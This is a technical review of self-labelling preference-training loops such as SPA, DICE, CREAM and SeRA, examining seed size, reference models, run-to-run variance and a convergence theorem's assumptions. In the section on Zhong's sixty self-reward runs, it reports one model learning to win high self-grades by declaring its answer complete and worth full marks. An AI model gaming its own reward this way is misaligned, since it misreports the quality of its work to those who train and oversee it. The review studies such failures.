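In their longest experiment, they dropped the reward model and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones over six rounds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five harder tests rose from 32.0% to 48.2%, about the same as models trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems. Even with labels based on checked answers, performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds. Sampling more varied answers helped somewhat, but they concluded that DPO doesn't explore enough to keep improving in longer training.

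## How much depends on the model that does the labelling

Any of several models could cause a loop to produce bad labels. The starting model may be weak or trained on too few preference pairs. A checkpoint partway through the loop may label badly even if the starting model was good. The implicit reward compares the policy with a reference model, so even a good checkpoint can rank answers badly if the developer picks the wrong reference.

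Most of the experiments vary the starting model, and a few vary the reference model. The labelling checkpoint is the hardest to study separately, because it usually also generated the answers it labels, and the next round of training starts from its weights.

### More seed data

Kim and colleagues ran SPA with four amounts of seed data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on the seed pairs and after two rounds of self-labelling.

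| Share of UltraFeedback labels | Seed pairs (approximate) | DPO alone | After two rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.85 | 10.36 | 2.51 |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.68 | 12.36 | 4.68 |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.03 | 16.23 | 7.20 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.37 | 18.52 | 7.15 |

The SPA paper concludes that the method's effectiveness doesn't depend on the size of the seed dataset. The loop did beat DPO alone at every size, but its gain nearly tripled between 500 and 2,000 pairs. The gain then stayed the same from 2,000 to 6,000 pairs, so the extra labels raised the score after the loop by about as much as they raised the score from DPO alone. The gain in raw win rate didn't level off, rising from 5.8 points with the smallest seed to 14.5 with the largest.

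The two smallest seeds gave the most surprising results. DPO on 500 or 1,000 pairs left the model's benchmark score close to the 7.58% it had after supervised fine-tuning, yet the loop improved both models. So the starting model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it can label. This fits what Razin and colleagues found with routes through networks, where a model learned to rank answers almost perfectly without learning to write them. Some of the gain may also have come from training on fresh answers and needed only slightly informative labels.

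More seed data also meant more training. The first DPO run made three passes over the pairs in batches of 32, or about 45 steps for the smallest seed and 560 for the largest. A model that has taken only 45 small steps has barely moved from its reference, so its implicit rewards may be mostly noise. Training longer on the same 500 pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the labels rather than the number of steps.

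### The luck of the draw

Two developers who each label 2,000 pairs will label different ones, so Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random draws of the seed data to see how much the choice of pairs matters.

| Measure | First draw | Second draw | Third draw | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone, length-controlled | 9.03 | 8.74 | 9.54 | 0.16 |
| SPA after two rounds, length-controlled | 16.23 | 13.77 | 16.38 | 2.10 |
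| DPO alone, raw | 7.68 | 7.17 | 7.59 | 0.07 |
| SPA after two rounds, raw | 19.94 | 20.06 | 19.74 | 0.03 |

On the length-controlled measure, the loop seems to amplify chance differences between draws. The variance is 13 times as large after self-labelling, and the draw that started lowest also finished lowest. Its deficit against the first draw grew from 0.3 points to 2.5.

But three draws are too few to establish this. If the true variances were equal and the scores followed a normal distribution, a ratio at least this large in that direction would turn up about one time in 14. Much of the contrast also comes from how close together the DPO scores are. Sampling error on the benchmark would by itself produce a variance of about 1.0 for the DPO models and 1.6 for the SPA models. The observed variance is close to this for the SPA models but far below it for the DPO models.

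The raw win rates show no sign of amplification. The second draw had the lowest raw score before the loop and the highest after it. Its length-controlled score was low, so this model probably won with longer answers. If so, the draw may have affected how much longer the answers became, with little effect on how often the judge preferred them.

Kim and colleagues argue that SPA is reliable because the lower end of its confidence interval, 13.36%, is above the strongest baseline, at 11.98%. However, 13.36 is exactly the mean of the three scores minus their variance, which isn't a confidence limit. The standard 95% interval for three scores with this mean and variance runs from about 11.9% to 19.1%, so it just includes the baseline. SPA is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

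The same variation makes the seed-size results harder to interpret. If the 2,000-pair run had used the second draw, it would have finished 1.4 points above the 1,000-pair run instead of 3.9.

### Other starting models

The loop can also run without any seed pairs. Kim and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and used the pretrained Mistral 7B as the reference, so the first implicit reward measured everything instruction tuning had changed. CREAM's first reward has a similar origin.

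The raw win rate rose from 6.31% to 9.79%, the length-controlled rate from 10.14% to 11.59%, and the MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 7.12. The length-controlled gain of 1.45 points is little more than the sampling error. This model started with a higher length-controlled score than the one trained on 2,000 seed pairs but gained far less. A plausible reason is that instruction tuning teaches a model what good answers look like without comparing two answers to the same prompt.

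Results with starting models from other families don't follow a simple pattern either. SPA improved Phi-2 slightly more than it improved the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-14B. But in CREAM, self-labelling worked much better with the stronger Llama-3 than with Llama-2.

Kim and colleagues also changed their settings between models, which makes the results harder to compare. The learning rate was ten times higher for Phi-2 than for Mistral and twenty times higher for the two larger models, which were also trained with a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Phi-2 stopped improving so early that the researchers report its score after a single round.

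Llama-3-8B gained 9.35 points in DICE but 0.86 in SPA, so we can't predict a model's gain from its name alone. DICE started from a version that other researchers had trained from the pretrained model, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on UltraFeedback. SPA started from Meta's own chat-tuned version, which scored six points higher before the self-training. DICE also corrected for length and sampled sixteen answers per prompt, while SPA sampled two, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the starting model.

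### What the score compares

The test in which Kim and colleagues compared their implicit reward with PairRM, starting from SPA's first-round checkpoint, also varied the reference model.

| Label for the second round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward against the initial SFT model | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward against the previous checkpoint | 13.73 | 17.66 |
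| PairRM, an external reward model | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Log-probability, with no reference model | 12.83 | 12.35 |

Some algebra explains why the first two versions of the implicit reward can disagree. Write π_SFT for the initial model, π_seed for the model after DPO on the seed pairs, and π₁ for the checkpoint after the first self-labelled round. Then

log( π₁ / π_SFT ) = log( π_seed / π_SFT ) + log( π₁ / π_seed )

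The first term on the right is what the model learned from the labelled pairs, and the second is what it learned from its own labels. Scoring against the initial model uses both terms, while scoring against the previous checkpoint uses only the second.

Suppose training on the seed pairs raised the log-probability of answer A by 4 and answer B by 1, and the self-labelled round then raised A by 1 and B by 2. A scores higher than B when both are measured against the initial model (5 to 3), but lower when they are measured against the previous checkpoint (1 to 2), because the second score leaves out what the model learned from the seed pairs.

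In the experiment, dropping that evidence reduced the improvement by 1.35 points, leaving about 70% of it. The difference is about the size of the sampling error, and each version was run only once, but the two references rank in the same order by raw win rate. The first self-labelled round may have passed on much of the information in the seed pairs, in which case the second term would still contain some of it.

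Labelling by log-probability alone also helped, by 2.3 points, nearly as much as SPA gained over two rounds from 500 seed pairs. Log-probability tends to favour short answers, which may be why the length-controlled win rate rose while the raw win rate hardly changed. Because such a crude labeller helps, part of the gain in the other runs probably depends little on the quality of the implicit reward.

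From its second self-labelled round on, DICE uses the reference that did worse in this test. Replay may partly offset this, since it returns original pairs to the training data that were dropped because of their score. That would fit the results for Zephyr, which improved in the second round with half the pairs replayed but not without replay. Llama depended much less on replay, though, and Chen and colleagues didn't test DICE with a fixed reference.

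A fixed reference is not enough to keep a loop stable. The plain loop that Wang and colleagues compared with CREAM also scored every answer against the initial model, but it collapsed on both Llama models. The first term of the sum in that loop came from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Keeping it in the score preserved what the model had learned from that training, which may not have included much about how to rank answers.

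### An outside check on the labels

CREAM compares two rankings of the same answers, and the second normally comes from the previous checkpoint. For the first round of self-labelling only, Wang and colleagues also tried taking the second ranking from the external reward model used in their Oracle runs. The latest checkpoint still wrote the answers and chose the labels, and the external model only helped determine how much to soften those labels. The figures are average accuracy over the five tests.

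| Model | Before self-labelling | Compared with the initial model | Compared with the external model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.24 | 81.72 | 81.58 |
| Llama-2 | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.16 |

The external model had almost no effect on Llama-3, but it turned a small loss for Llama-2 into a small gain. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama-3's better starting alignment, which they think makes its own earlier version a good enough check. With the external model, Llama-2's accuracy rose by more than three points on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA but fell by almost two on maths.

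It's unclear how the external model could have helped this much. In CREAM's standard version, a second ranking affects training only through a single number, C. If this test worked the same way, setting C by hand could have matched the result. But the best hand-picked value gave Llama-2 only 48.22% after the same round. Wang and colleagues searched in steps of 0.2, so they may have missed a better value, or results may vary between runs by more than sampling error accounts for.

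Labelling with several models trained in slightly different ways helped only a little. In each round, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3 with different learning rates and had all three score the answers. Ranking by the average of the three rewards gave 81.34% accuracy after two rounds, compared with 80.71% for the plain loop and 83.37% for CREAM. Ranking by the lowest of the three gave 80.98%. The three models learned from the same data, so they probably shared many of their mistakes.

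### Sixty runs from one model

Self-training loops that start from the same model can diverge by chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter chat model, on its own grades in 60 separate runs. Every run used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most of the prompts were about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings or what it thought about AI risk, and the rest included moral dilemmas.

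After each answer, the model chose a reward from 0 to 9 in response to a follow-up question that gave no criteria. In 30 runs, the question was what reward the model would give its answer. In the other 30, the model was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The runs used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt (16 here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

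The runs produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, one took on the persona of a loyal party member, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to get high grades by declaring its answer complete and worth full marks. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen, but trained versions gave other identities, including Llama-3 and the "Guardian Angel of China". Zhong also found that many of the trained models said yes to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious are little evidence that they are.

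GRPO compares each answer's grade with the average for the same prompt, which may explain how chance could have such large effects. When asked to grade its own answers before training, the model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were a 9. If all 16 answers to a prompt get a 9, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the grades. Early training therefore depends on the few answers that happen to get a different grade. Those first updates change both the answers and the grades, and later updates build on them.

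Unlike DICE and SPA, this loop uses prompted judging, so the score has no reference model, and no preference pairs shape the first labels. The labeller also changes at every one of the 600 steps instead of once per round, and questions about a model's feelings have fewer clearly wrong answers than ordinary instructions do. These differences probably make it easier for the model to drift. Zhong describes the work as a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately.

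The experiment still helps in judging the others, most of which report a single run. The 30 runs with the same follow-up question started from the same model and used the same sequence of prompts, so their differences must have come from randomness during training. A loop with a better anchored score might vary much less, but confirming that would require repeated runs.

### Changing the labeller partway through

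No published experiment on implicit-reward loops appears to have deliberately damaged one checkpoint and tracked the effects over later rounds. The closest is the second-round test by Kim and colleagues, which replaced the labeller but stopped after that round. Some work on other kinds of self-training comes close.

*Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) varied how long each intermediate model trained before it labelled more data. The models labelled speech for emotion and prominence (which words the speaker stresses). With 50 passes over the data per round, labelling accuracy fell sharply. In one test of prominence, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed labels and false alarms, dropped from about 0.45 to 0.24. The emotion labels became clearly worse than the seed model's. Ten passes per round gave the most consistent results, though three sometimes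 did better in late rounds. The same starting model can lead to a stable or a failing loop, depending on how long the later models train. But the experiment changed the labeller in every round, so it doesn't show whether a loop could recover from one bad round.

Developers can also make the loop less dependent on any single checkpoint. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model that writes problems, checks them and supervises the training is a running average of the student model's weights over many steps. A bad update has little effect on the average unless later updates push in the same direction. The paper argues that only improvements that persist across batches enter the loop. Persistent errors would enter it too, so averaging should help more against random mistakes than against a steady bias, such as a preference for long answers.

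*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind CREAM) changes which checkpoints write the answers. The current model still grades every answer by prompted judging. The rejected answer comes from the initial model if that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. To get better chosen answers, the method trains a temporary "future" model for one round and uses its best answer if the current model grades it higher than its own best answer. The method then discards the future model and trains the current one on the resulting pairs.

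With Llama-3.1-8B, this method reached a 29.44% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar compute. The current model graded the answers in both cases, so changing which models wrote them was enough to make a large difference. Replacing a whole checkpoint in a loop would change both the writer and the labeller, so the result wouldn't show which of them mattered.

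### How to test the effect of one bad checkpoint

A useful test would therefore replace the labeller for one round and leave everything else alone. It could work like this:

1. Run the seed DPO and one ordinary self-labelling round, then have the resulting checkpoint write several answers to each new prompt. Save these answers.
2. Label the same answers in four ways: with the ordinary checkpoint, with a deliberately damaged copy, with an accurate external reward model, and with the ordinary checkpoint's labels after reversing some at random. Choose the number of reversals so that the last set is as accurate overall as the damaged copy's.
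3. Train four models on the four sets of labels, starting from the ordinary checkpoint's weights each time and using the same reference and number of steps.
4. Return all four to the ordinary loop, in which each labels its own answers, for at least two more rounds.

A developer could damage the copy by training it to prefer longer answers, then compare the results with those from randomly reversed labels to see whether a consistent bias does more lasting harm than the same number of random errors.

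The main result would be how the gap between the damaged and ordinary runs changes after step 3. Suppose the gap is 4 points and each later round multiplies it by a factor *a*. After three more rounds, the gap would be half a point if *a* is 0.5 and 13.5 points if *a* is 1.5. Critics of self-labelling expect *a* to be above 1, at least for biased labels, while the theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* predicts that the influence of a weak start fades over repeated rounds.

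The answer may depend on the reference model, so the test should cover both SPA's and DICE's scoring. Suppose the bad labels lead to a checkpoint that makes answers with lists e³ times as probable as they should be. In the next round, both methods score those answers too high. In the following round, DICE uses the faulty checkpoint as its reference, which subtracts the error from the score, although the model may still write too many lists. SPA keeps comparing with the initial model, so its score retains what the model learned from the seed pairs, but also retains the error until training removes it.

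Measuring label accuracy in every round would show whether the labeller itself had recovered. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) checked every round's training labels against an answer key. In one version of its addition task, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 3.2%. But the problems also got longer each round, which gave the method more places to make a mistake, so the fall doesn't mean the model was getting worse at labelling. A checkpoint test would have a similar problem, because each model's new answers may become easier or harder to rank. Testing every checkpoint on one fixed set of answers as well would separate the two effects.

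The test would also need about nine runs per labeller to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, if scores vary as much as they did across SPA's three seed draws. Kim and colleagues report five to six hours per 10,000 prompts on four graphics cards. At that rate, nine three-round runs for each of four labellers would take a little under a month.

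## Whether repetition repairs a weak starting model

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues use a proof to argue that one round of self-training can fail badly if the starting model is poor, but that the effect of the poor start shrinks exponentially with further rounds. If they are right, a developer with a weak model could compensate by running the loop for longer.

However, the proof is about how confident a model becomes in the answer it ranks highest, and it holds whether or not that answer is good. One of its assumptions also removes most of the benefit of repetition, even for confidence.

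### Measuring a weak start

Fu and colleagues analyse a loop whose only reward is the current model's log-probability. Kim and colleagues also tried this reward for one round of SPA, and it helped a little.

For each prompt x, let y*(x) be the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. The policy condition number κ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by that probability:

κ = average over x of 1 / π( y*(x) | x )

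A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt has κ = 1. If the most likely answer is 50 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so κ is about 194. A developer would need to draw about 194 samples on average to see that answer once. For a 500-token answer with the same probability per token, κ would be about 10²³.

A high κ therefore means the model spreads its probability over many answers, possibly because it has learned little or because there are many good ways to answer.

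*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same quantity, which it calls the coverage coefficient, to analyse a single round of self-training.

### The limit on a single round

Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its most likely answer a probability of 50% or less. Above 50%, greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, always produces that answer, because each token in it must have a probability above 50% given the ones before it. At or below 50%, greedy decoding can pick a different first token and miss the answer.

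For some hard problems, the share of prompts that fail after one round is at least of the order of

√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number, n is the number of samples, and |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. With κ₀ = 194, log|Π| = 10 and n = 10,000, this comes to 44%, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. It takes a hundred times as many samples to bring it down to 4.4%.

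The proof constructs a deliberately hard problem. Most prompts have only one possible answer, so sampling from them gives the learner no information. Each remaining prompt has many possible answers, and the most likely one is only about twice as likely as any other. With too few samples, the learner has to guess which one it is. The bound shows that no method can solve every such problem with fewer samples, but an actual model with the same κ may be much easier to improve.

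The theorem and its proof also define failure differently. The theorem uses the new model's most likely answer, while the proof uses the starting model's. A procedure that ignored the data and always replied "yes" would never fail by the theorem's definition, because it would put all its probability on one answer, but it would usually fail by the proof's. The bound makes sense as a limit on how well one round can find and reinforce the starting model's most likely answer, which is how Huang and colleagues state their version. Fu and colleagues' bound is essentially that earlier result solved for the failure rate instead of the number of samples.

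### The argument for many rounds

The multi-round theorem uses two more constants, both of which Fu and colleagues assume are above zero. The minimum confidence c is the lowest probability that any checkpoint assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt. The margin γ, which is different from the margin in the DPO loss, is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely, over all prompts and rounds.

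The argument then goes as follows.

1. Bound the failures in one round. The share of prompts on which the new model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of √κ / (γδ√n), where κ belongs to the checkpoint before it. This requires a small β, of the order of 1/√n.
2. Use this to bound the next κ. Since κ is an average of inverse probabilities, it can only be large if many prompts have an unlikely favourite, and step 1 limits how many do. The result has the form κₜ ≤ M + K√κₜ₋₁, where M = 1 + 1/c and K gets smaller as n grows.
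3. Repeat step 2. Large values shrink quickly because of the square root. With M = 3 and K = 1, a κ of 194 falls to 16.9, then 7.1, 5.7 and 5.4, and settles at 5.3.
4. Put the bound for the second-to-last checkpoint back into step 1.

After T rounds, the share of prompts that fail is at most of the order of

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The starting model appears only in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. The first term does not shrink with T, so more rounds can't lower the failure rate below a certain floor, though more data per round lowers that floor in proportion to 1/√n. Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop first stabilises a weak model and then learns as efficiently as if it had started from a good one.

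### The assumption about minimum confidence

The numbers in step 3 can't occur together under the theorem's definitions. M = 3 means c is 0.5, so every checkpoint, including the starting model, gives its favourite a probability of at least 50% on every prompt. The starting model's κ₀ is therefore at most 2. If κ₀ is 194, the starting model's favourite has a probability of 1/194 or less on some prompts. M is then at least 195, and the recursion takes κ from 194 to above 195.

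The definition of c implies that κ is at most 1/c in every round. This limit is tighter than the one the recursion gives, and it doesn't depend on any proof about training.

Since √κ₀ is at most 1/√c, the term that fades never makes up more than half of the final bound. Suppose that every favourite starts with a probability of 1/194, that this is also the minimum over all rounds, and that each round uses 10,000 samples. The expression in brackets is then 27.9 after one round, 18.8 after two and 15.6 after three, and it never falls below 13.9. Step 1 by itself gives about 13.9 after a single round, so the theorem doesn't show that many rounds are better than one. Fu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of rounds needed to make the starting model's influence negligible, log(cκ₀) / log(1 + √(nc)). Because cκ₀ is at most 1, the formula always gives zero or less.

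Defining c without the starting model would avoid this problem, but the theorem would then assume that the first round had already made the model reasonably confident on every prompt, which is most of what the theorem was meant to prove.

The margin assumption is also strong, because two answers that differ only in a comma can have almost the same probability, and the bound grows as 1/γ. If the closest pair on any prompt has probabilities in the ratio 51 to 49, γ is 0.04 and the bound is 25 times what it would be with γ = 1.

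### Linear softmax models

The multi-round formula also omits a factor of roughly log|Π|. If Π contains every possible setting of a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, log|Π| is about 78 billion, so the bound is useless for any realistic n.

Fu and colleagues therefore work out a simpler case, the linear softmax model:

π(y | x) ∝ exp( ⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩ )

Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers that describe the prompt and answer, and training adjusts only the weights θ. The omitted factor becomes (d · log(nB/(dρ)))^(3/2), where B is a cap on the size of the weights and ρ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. If most of the variation in the features lies along a few directions, log n can replace d. Even then, with 10,000 samples per round, B = 1 and ρ = 5%, the bound on the failure rate is about 12 before dividing by γδ. A bound on a probability is informative only if it is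 below 1, which would require very small omitted constants or far more data than DICE used in a round.

The linear case is still useful because it shows what each round does. With unlimited data, the best update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

In a linear softmax model, this multiplies all the weights by 1 + 1/β and leaves their direction unchanged. Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who knew the weights could do this without training. The growth in the weights also makes another of the theorem's assumptions harder to satisfy, that the set of allowed models always contains the best update. With β = 0.01, each round would multiply the weights by 101, and they would soon exceed any reasonable cap.

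### A confident model can be wrong

The update never changes which answer is most probable. Suppose a model gives one answer to a prompt a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, with β = 1 so that the changes are gradual. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, depending on which answer is correct.

| Round | The favourite is correct | One of the others is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 |
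| 1 | 47 | 26 |
| 2 | 61 | 19 |
| 3 | 83 | 8 |
| 4 | 98 | 1 |

The probabilities are the same in both columns, so κ, c and γ are too. The theorem treats both models as equally successful.

A model that starts confidently wrong meets the conditions even more easily. If it assigns 90% probability to one wrong answer for each prompt, κ₀ is 1.1, c can be 0.9, and γ is at least 2.2. This is an excellent starting model by the theorem's measure, but further rounds reduce its accuracy from at most 10% towards zero.

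Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and don't fit an outside preference. But they also present the result as an explanation of how a model's alignment can improve without human supervision. That explanation requires the model's preferred answers to be good, which Fu and colleagues don't prove.

Huang and colleagues observe that self-training can't give a model new information, but can make the information it already has easier to use. They call this process sharpening. A model can quickly compute the probability of any answer it is given, but finding its most likely answer may take a very long search. Training on the most likely of many samples does part of that search in advance. Whether this improves the results depends on whether likely answers are good answers, which they treat as an empirical question.

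On this account, repetition can repair one kind of weakness, in which the right answer is already the model's most likely answer but still has a low probability. Sharpening makes the model give that answer more often. In the ideal case, accuracy rises until it equals the share of prompts on which the model's most likely answer is right.

The reward applies to exact wording, so it can favour a wrong answer even when the model usually answers correctly. Suppose a model words the right answer in ten different ways, each with a probability of 5%, and gives one wrong answer with a probability of 30%. The remaining 20% is spread thinly over many other answers. The model is right half the time, but its most likely response is wrong. One update with β = 1 would reduce its accuracy to about 22%.

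### Does confidence go with correctness?

Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 50 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. They used several small models and GPT-3.5 on tasks such as mathematics, science questions and logic. This method beat a single random sample in every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, but did so on at least one task for every model.

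Log-probability was a poor reward when the model was bad at the task, as with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It also favoured short answers, which hurt GPT-3.5 on grade-school maths because the model skipped its reasoning. Rewarding the average log-probability per token, or the most common final answer, generally worked better.

They then fine-tuned two models on the most likely of 50 samples. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on difficult maths problems and 12% on logic questions, but only 2% on grade-school maths. Mistral-7B gained 9% on the difficult problems, though results varied widely between runs. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint in each run. They show that a single round of sharpening can help a model that already does reasonably well, but they don't test whether repeated rounds can improve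 a weak one.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied the effect of many updates in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using rewards that come only from the model itself. They proved that with a reward based on majority vote, the model converges to whichever answer had the majority at the start, right or wrong, provided the majority never changes during training.

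They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log-probability per token. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

There is some hope for weak models, because training on bad labels for one problem can still help with another. The single-prompt calculations above can't capture this effect. He and colleagues trained the model on each of six problems for which its highest-scoring samples were mostly wrong, and tested it on two problems it hadn't trained on. Both went from wrong to right. But the same two problems had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. Its highest-scoring samples for them were already mostly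 right, so sharpening could reinforce correct answers.

A model's confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers, for five rounds. The model became more confident, but its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. On the 20% of questions it was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

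This loop had no reward and no preference pairs, and training on exact samples from a model shouldn't change it on average. Sumit and colleagues traced the extra confidence mainly to training on every answer twice, and partly to a sampling rule that left out unlikely tokens. When they trained on each answer once and dropped the sampling rule, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed flat, though they tested this in only one run. A loop that rewards log-probability favours confidence by design, so it would presumably increase confidence more.

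### How Llama-2 could still get worse

In CREAM's experiments, the plain loop made Llama-2 much less accurate over two rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how much probability a model gives its most likely answer, not whether that answer is correct. Llama-2 could have become more confident on nearly every prompt while its accuracy fell.

The theorem also doesn't cover the plain loop used on Llama-2. It assumes that training fits the size of each reward difference, but that loop used hard labels. The loop also used the implicit reward, which can change which answer the model favours. The table shows an example with three answers, in percent. The last two columns show the result of the next ideal update with each reward, again using β = 1 for log-probability.

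| Answer | Initial model | Current checkpoint | Next, log-probability | Next, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 78 | 39 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 20 | 59 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Log-probability reinforces A because it is already the most likely answer, while the implicit reward favours B because earlier training tripled B's probability. If B is the better answer, the implicit reward can correct the model's preference for A, which log-probability would have entrenched. If A is better, the model loses a good answer it used to give most of the time.

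Repeating the ideal update doesn't fix a bad ranking here either. For each answer, s is the log-ratio between the current checkpoint's probability of that answer and the initial model's. If every round scores answers against the initial model, as in CREAM's plain loop and SPA, each update doubles s, up to a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. If every round scores answers against the preceding checkpoint, as in DICE, each update adds the first round's s again. In both cases, the order of the implicit rewards stays the same after the first round, and the model converges to the answer that ranked highest then. In the example, B's probability reaches 93% after one more update.

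In the ideal case, repetition can repair a weak starting model if the model initially ranks answers correctly but gives the better ones too little probability. If the initial ranking is wrong, repetition only reinforces it. Real training can turn out better or worse than this, because it uses limited samples and what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides direct evidence that wrong labels can cause such a collapse in a related kind of training, reinforcement learning with majority-vote labels. Performance rose at first and then dropped sharply, and label accuracy had been falling steadily before the drop. When the researchers masked the wrong labels, training stayed stable. Masking them requires the correct answers, which a self-labelling loop doesn't have.

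A guarantee that repetition improves quality would need some link between the reward and good answers. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* analyses a loop with such a link, in which the model trains only on outputs verified with a reward. Its guarantees are for the expected reward, not the model's confidence. A better model gets more of its outputs accepted, so the next round has more training data. This continues until the improvement levels off.

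## Whether filtering by confidence or agreement removes the errors

Repeating the loop can't correct a ranking that is wrong from the start, so developers try to keep wrong labels out of the training data. They have no human labels for the new answers, so they look for signs that a label is doubtful. A confidence filter drops or softens pairs with small margins, as SPA does with the 10% of pairs whose margins are smallest. An agreement filter does the same to pairs that two labellers rank differently. CREAM applies a version of this to a whole round, softening every label more when two checkpoints agree less.

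Both filters can remove random errors, but a confidence filter misses errors with large margins, and an agreement filter misses errors that both labellers make.

### When a large margin means a correct label

A confidence filter works if labels with larger margins are more often right. With a perfectly calibrated reward, labels with a margin of 3 would be right 95% of the time, and labels with a margin of 0.1 only 52%. The filter would then mostly remove labels that are little better than chance.

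If the reward is biased, filtering by confidence can make the labels less accurate. Suppose that in 50 of 100 pairs, the two answers are about equally long, the margins are around 0.3, and 80% of the labels are right. In the other 50, one answer is much longer, its length pushes the margin up to around 1, and only half of the labels are right. Overall, 65% of the labels are right, but if a developer keeps only the half with the largest margins, that falls to 50%. This could easily happen in practice, since DICE's chosen answers were over 1,000 characters longer than the rejected ones before the length correction.

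Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, used margins to filter both old and new pairs. Their method has four steps.

1. Run DPO on the full set of labelled pairs, which came from UltraFeedback in the main experiments.
2. Compute the margin of every labelled pair under the resulting checkpoint, and keep the 70% with the largest margins.
3. Sample four answers to each prompt and pair the one with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest. Keep the new pairs with the largest margins, enough to bring the dataset back to its original size.
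4. Run DPO on the combined pairs with the latest checkpoint as the reference, then repeat steps 2 and 3 and train once more.

The last round scores answers with a mixture of two log-ratios:

r(x, y) = 0.7 · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + 0.3 · log( π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the SFT model, and π₁ and π₂ are the first two checkpoints. The second term brings back some of what the model learned in its first DPO run, when all the labels came from outside the model.

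SeRA filters old pairs by both agreement and confidence, but new pairs only by confidence. GPT-4 labelled the old pairs, so if the model ranks two answers the other way round, the margin is negative and the filter will probably drop the pair. For a new pair, the label comes from the same reward as the margin, so the margin is never negative, even if the label is wrong.

### Finding errors that someone else made

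Ko and colleagues tested the filter by randomly reversing some of the UltraFeedback labels before training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of UltraFeedback test prompts on which Claude 3 preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's. Iterative DPO resets the reference model each round, and rDPO is a version of DPO designed for noisy labels.

| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
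|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 64.4 | 63.5 | 56.2 |
| IPO | 64.7 | 69.0 | 62.2 |
| rDPO | not reported | 70.6 | 61.0 |
| SeRA | 73.1 | 71.1 | 68.3 |

SeRA lost fewer than five points even with 40% of the labels reversed. But even a perfect filter would have left some errors in that test, because SeRA keeps 70 of every 100 pairs. If every original label was right, only 60 would still be correct after the reversal, so at least 10 of the pairs kept would be wrong. The differences between methods are also noisy, since IPO's score rose when 20% of the labels were reversed.

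These errors were random, so they were unrelated to what the model had learned to prefer. A model that has learned the general pattern in the data will rank many of the reversed pairs opposite to their labels, which gives them negative margins. When a model labels its own data, the labels and the margins come from the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter would find errors in those labels.

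In TinyLlama trained on all the UltraFeedback pairs, the margin explained only 7% of the variation in the gap between GPT-4's scores for the two answers (R² = 0.07), so a larger margin is a weak sign of a larger difference in quality.

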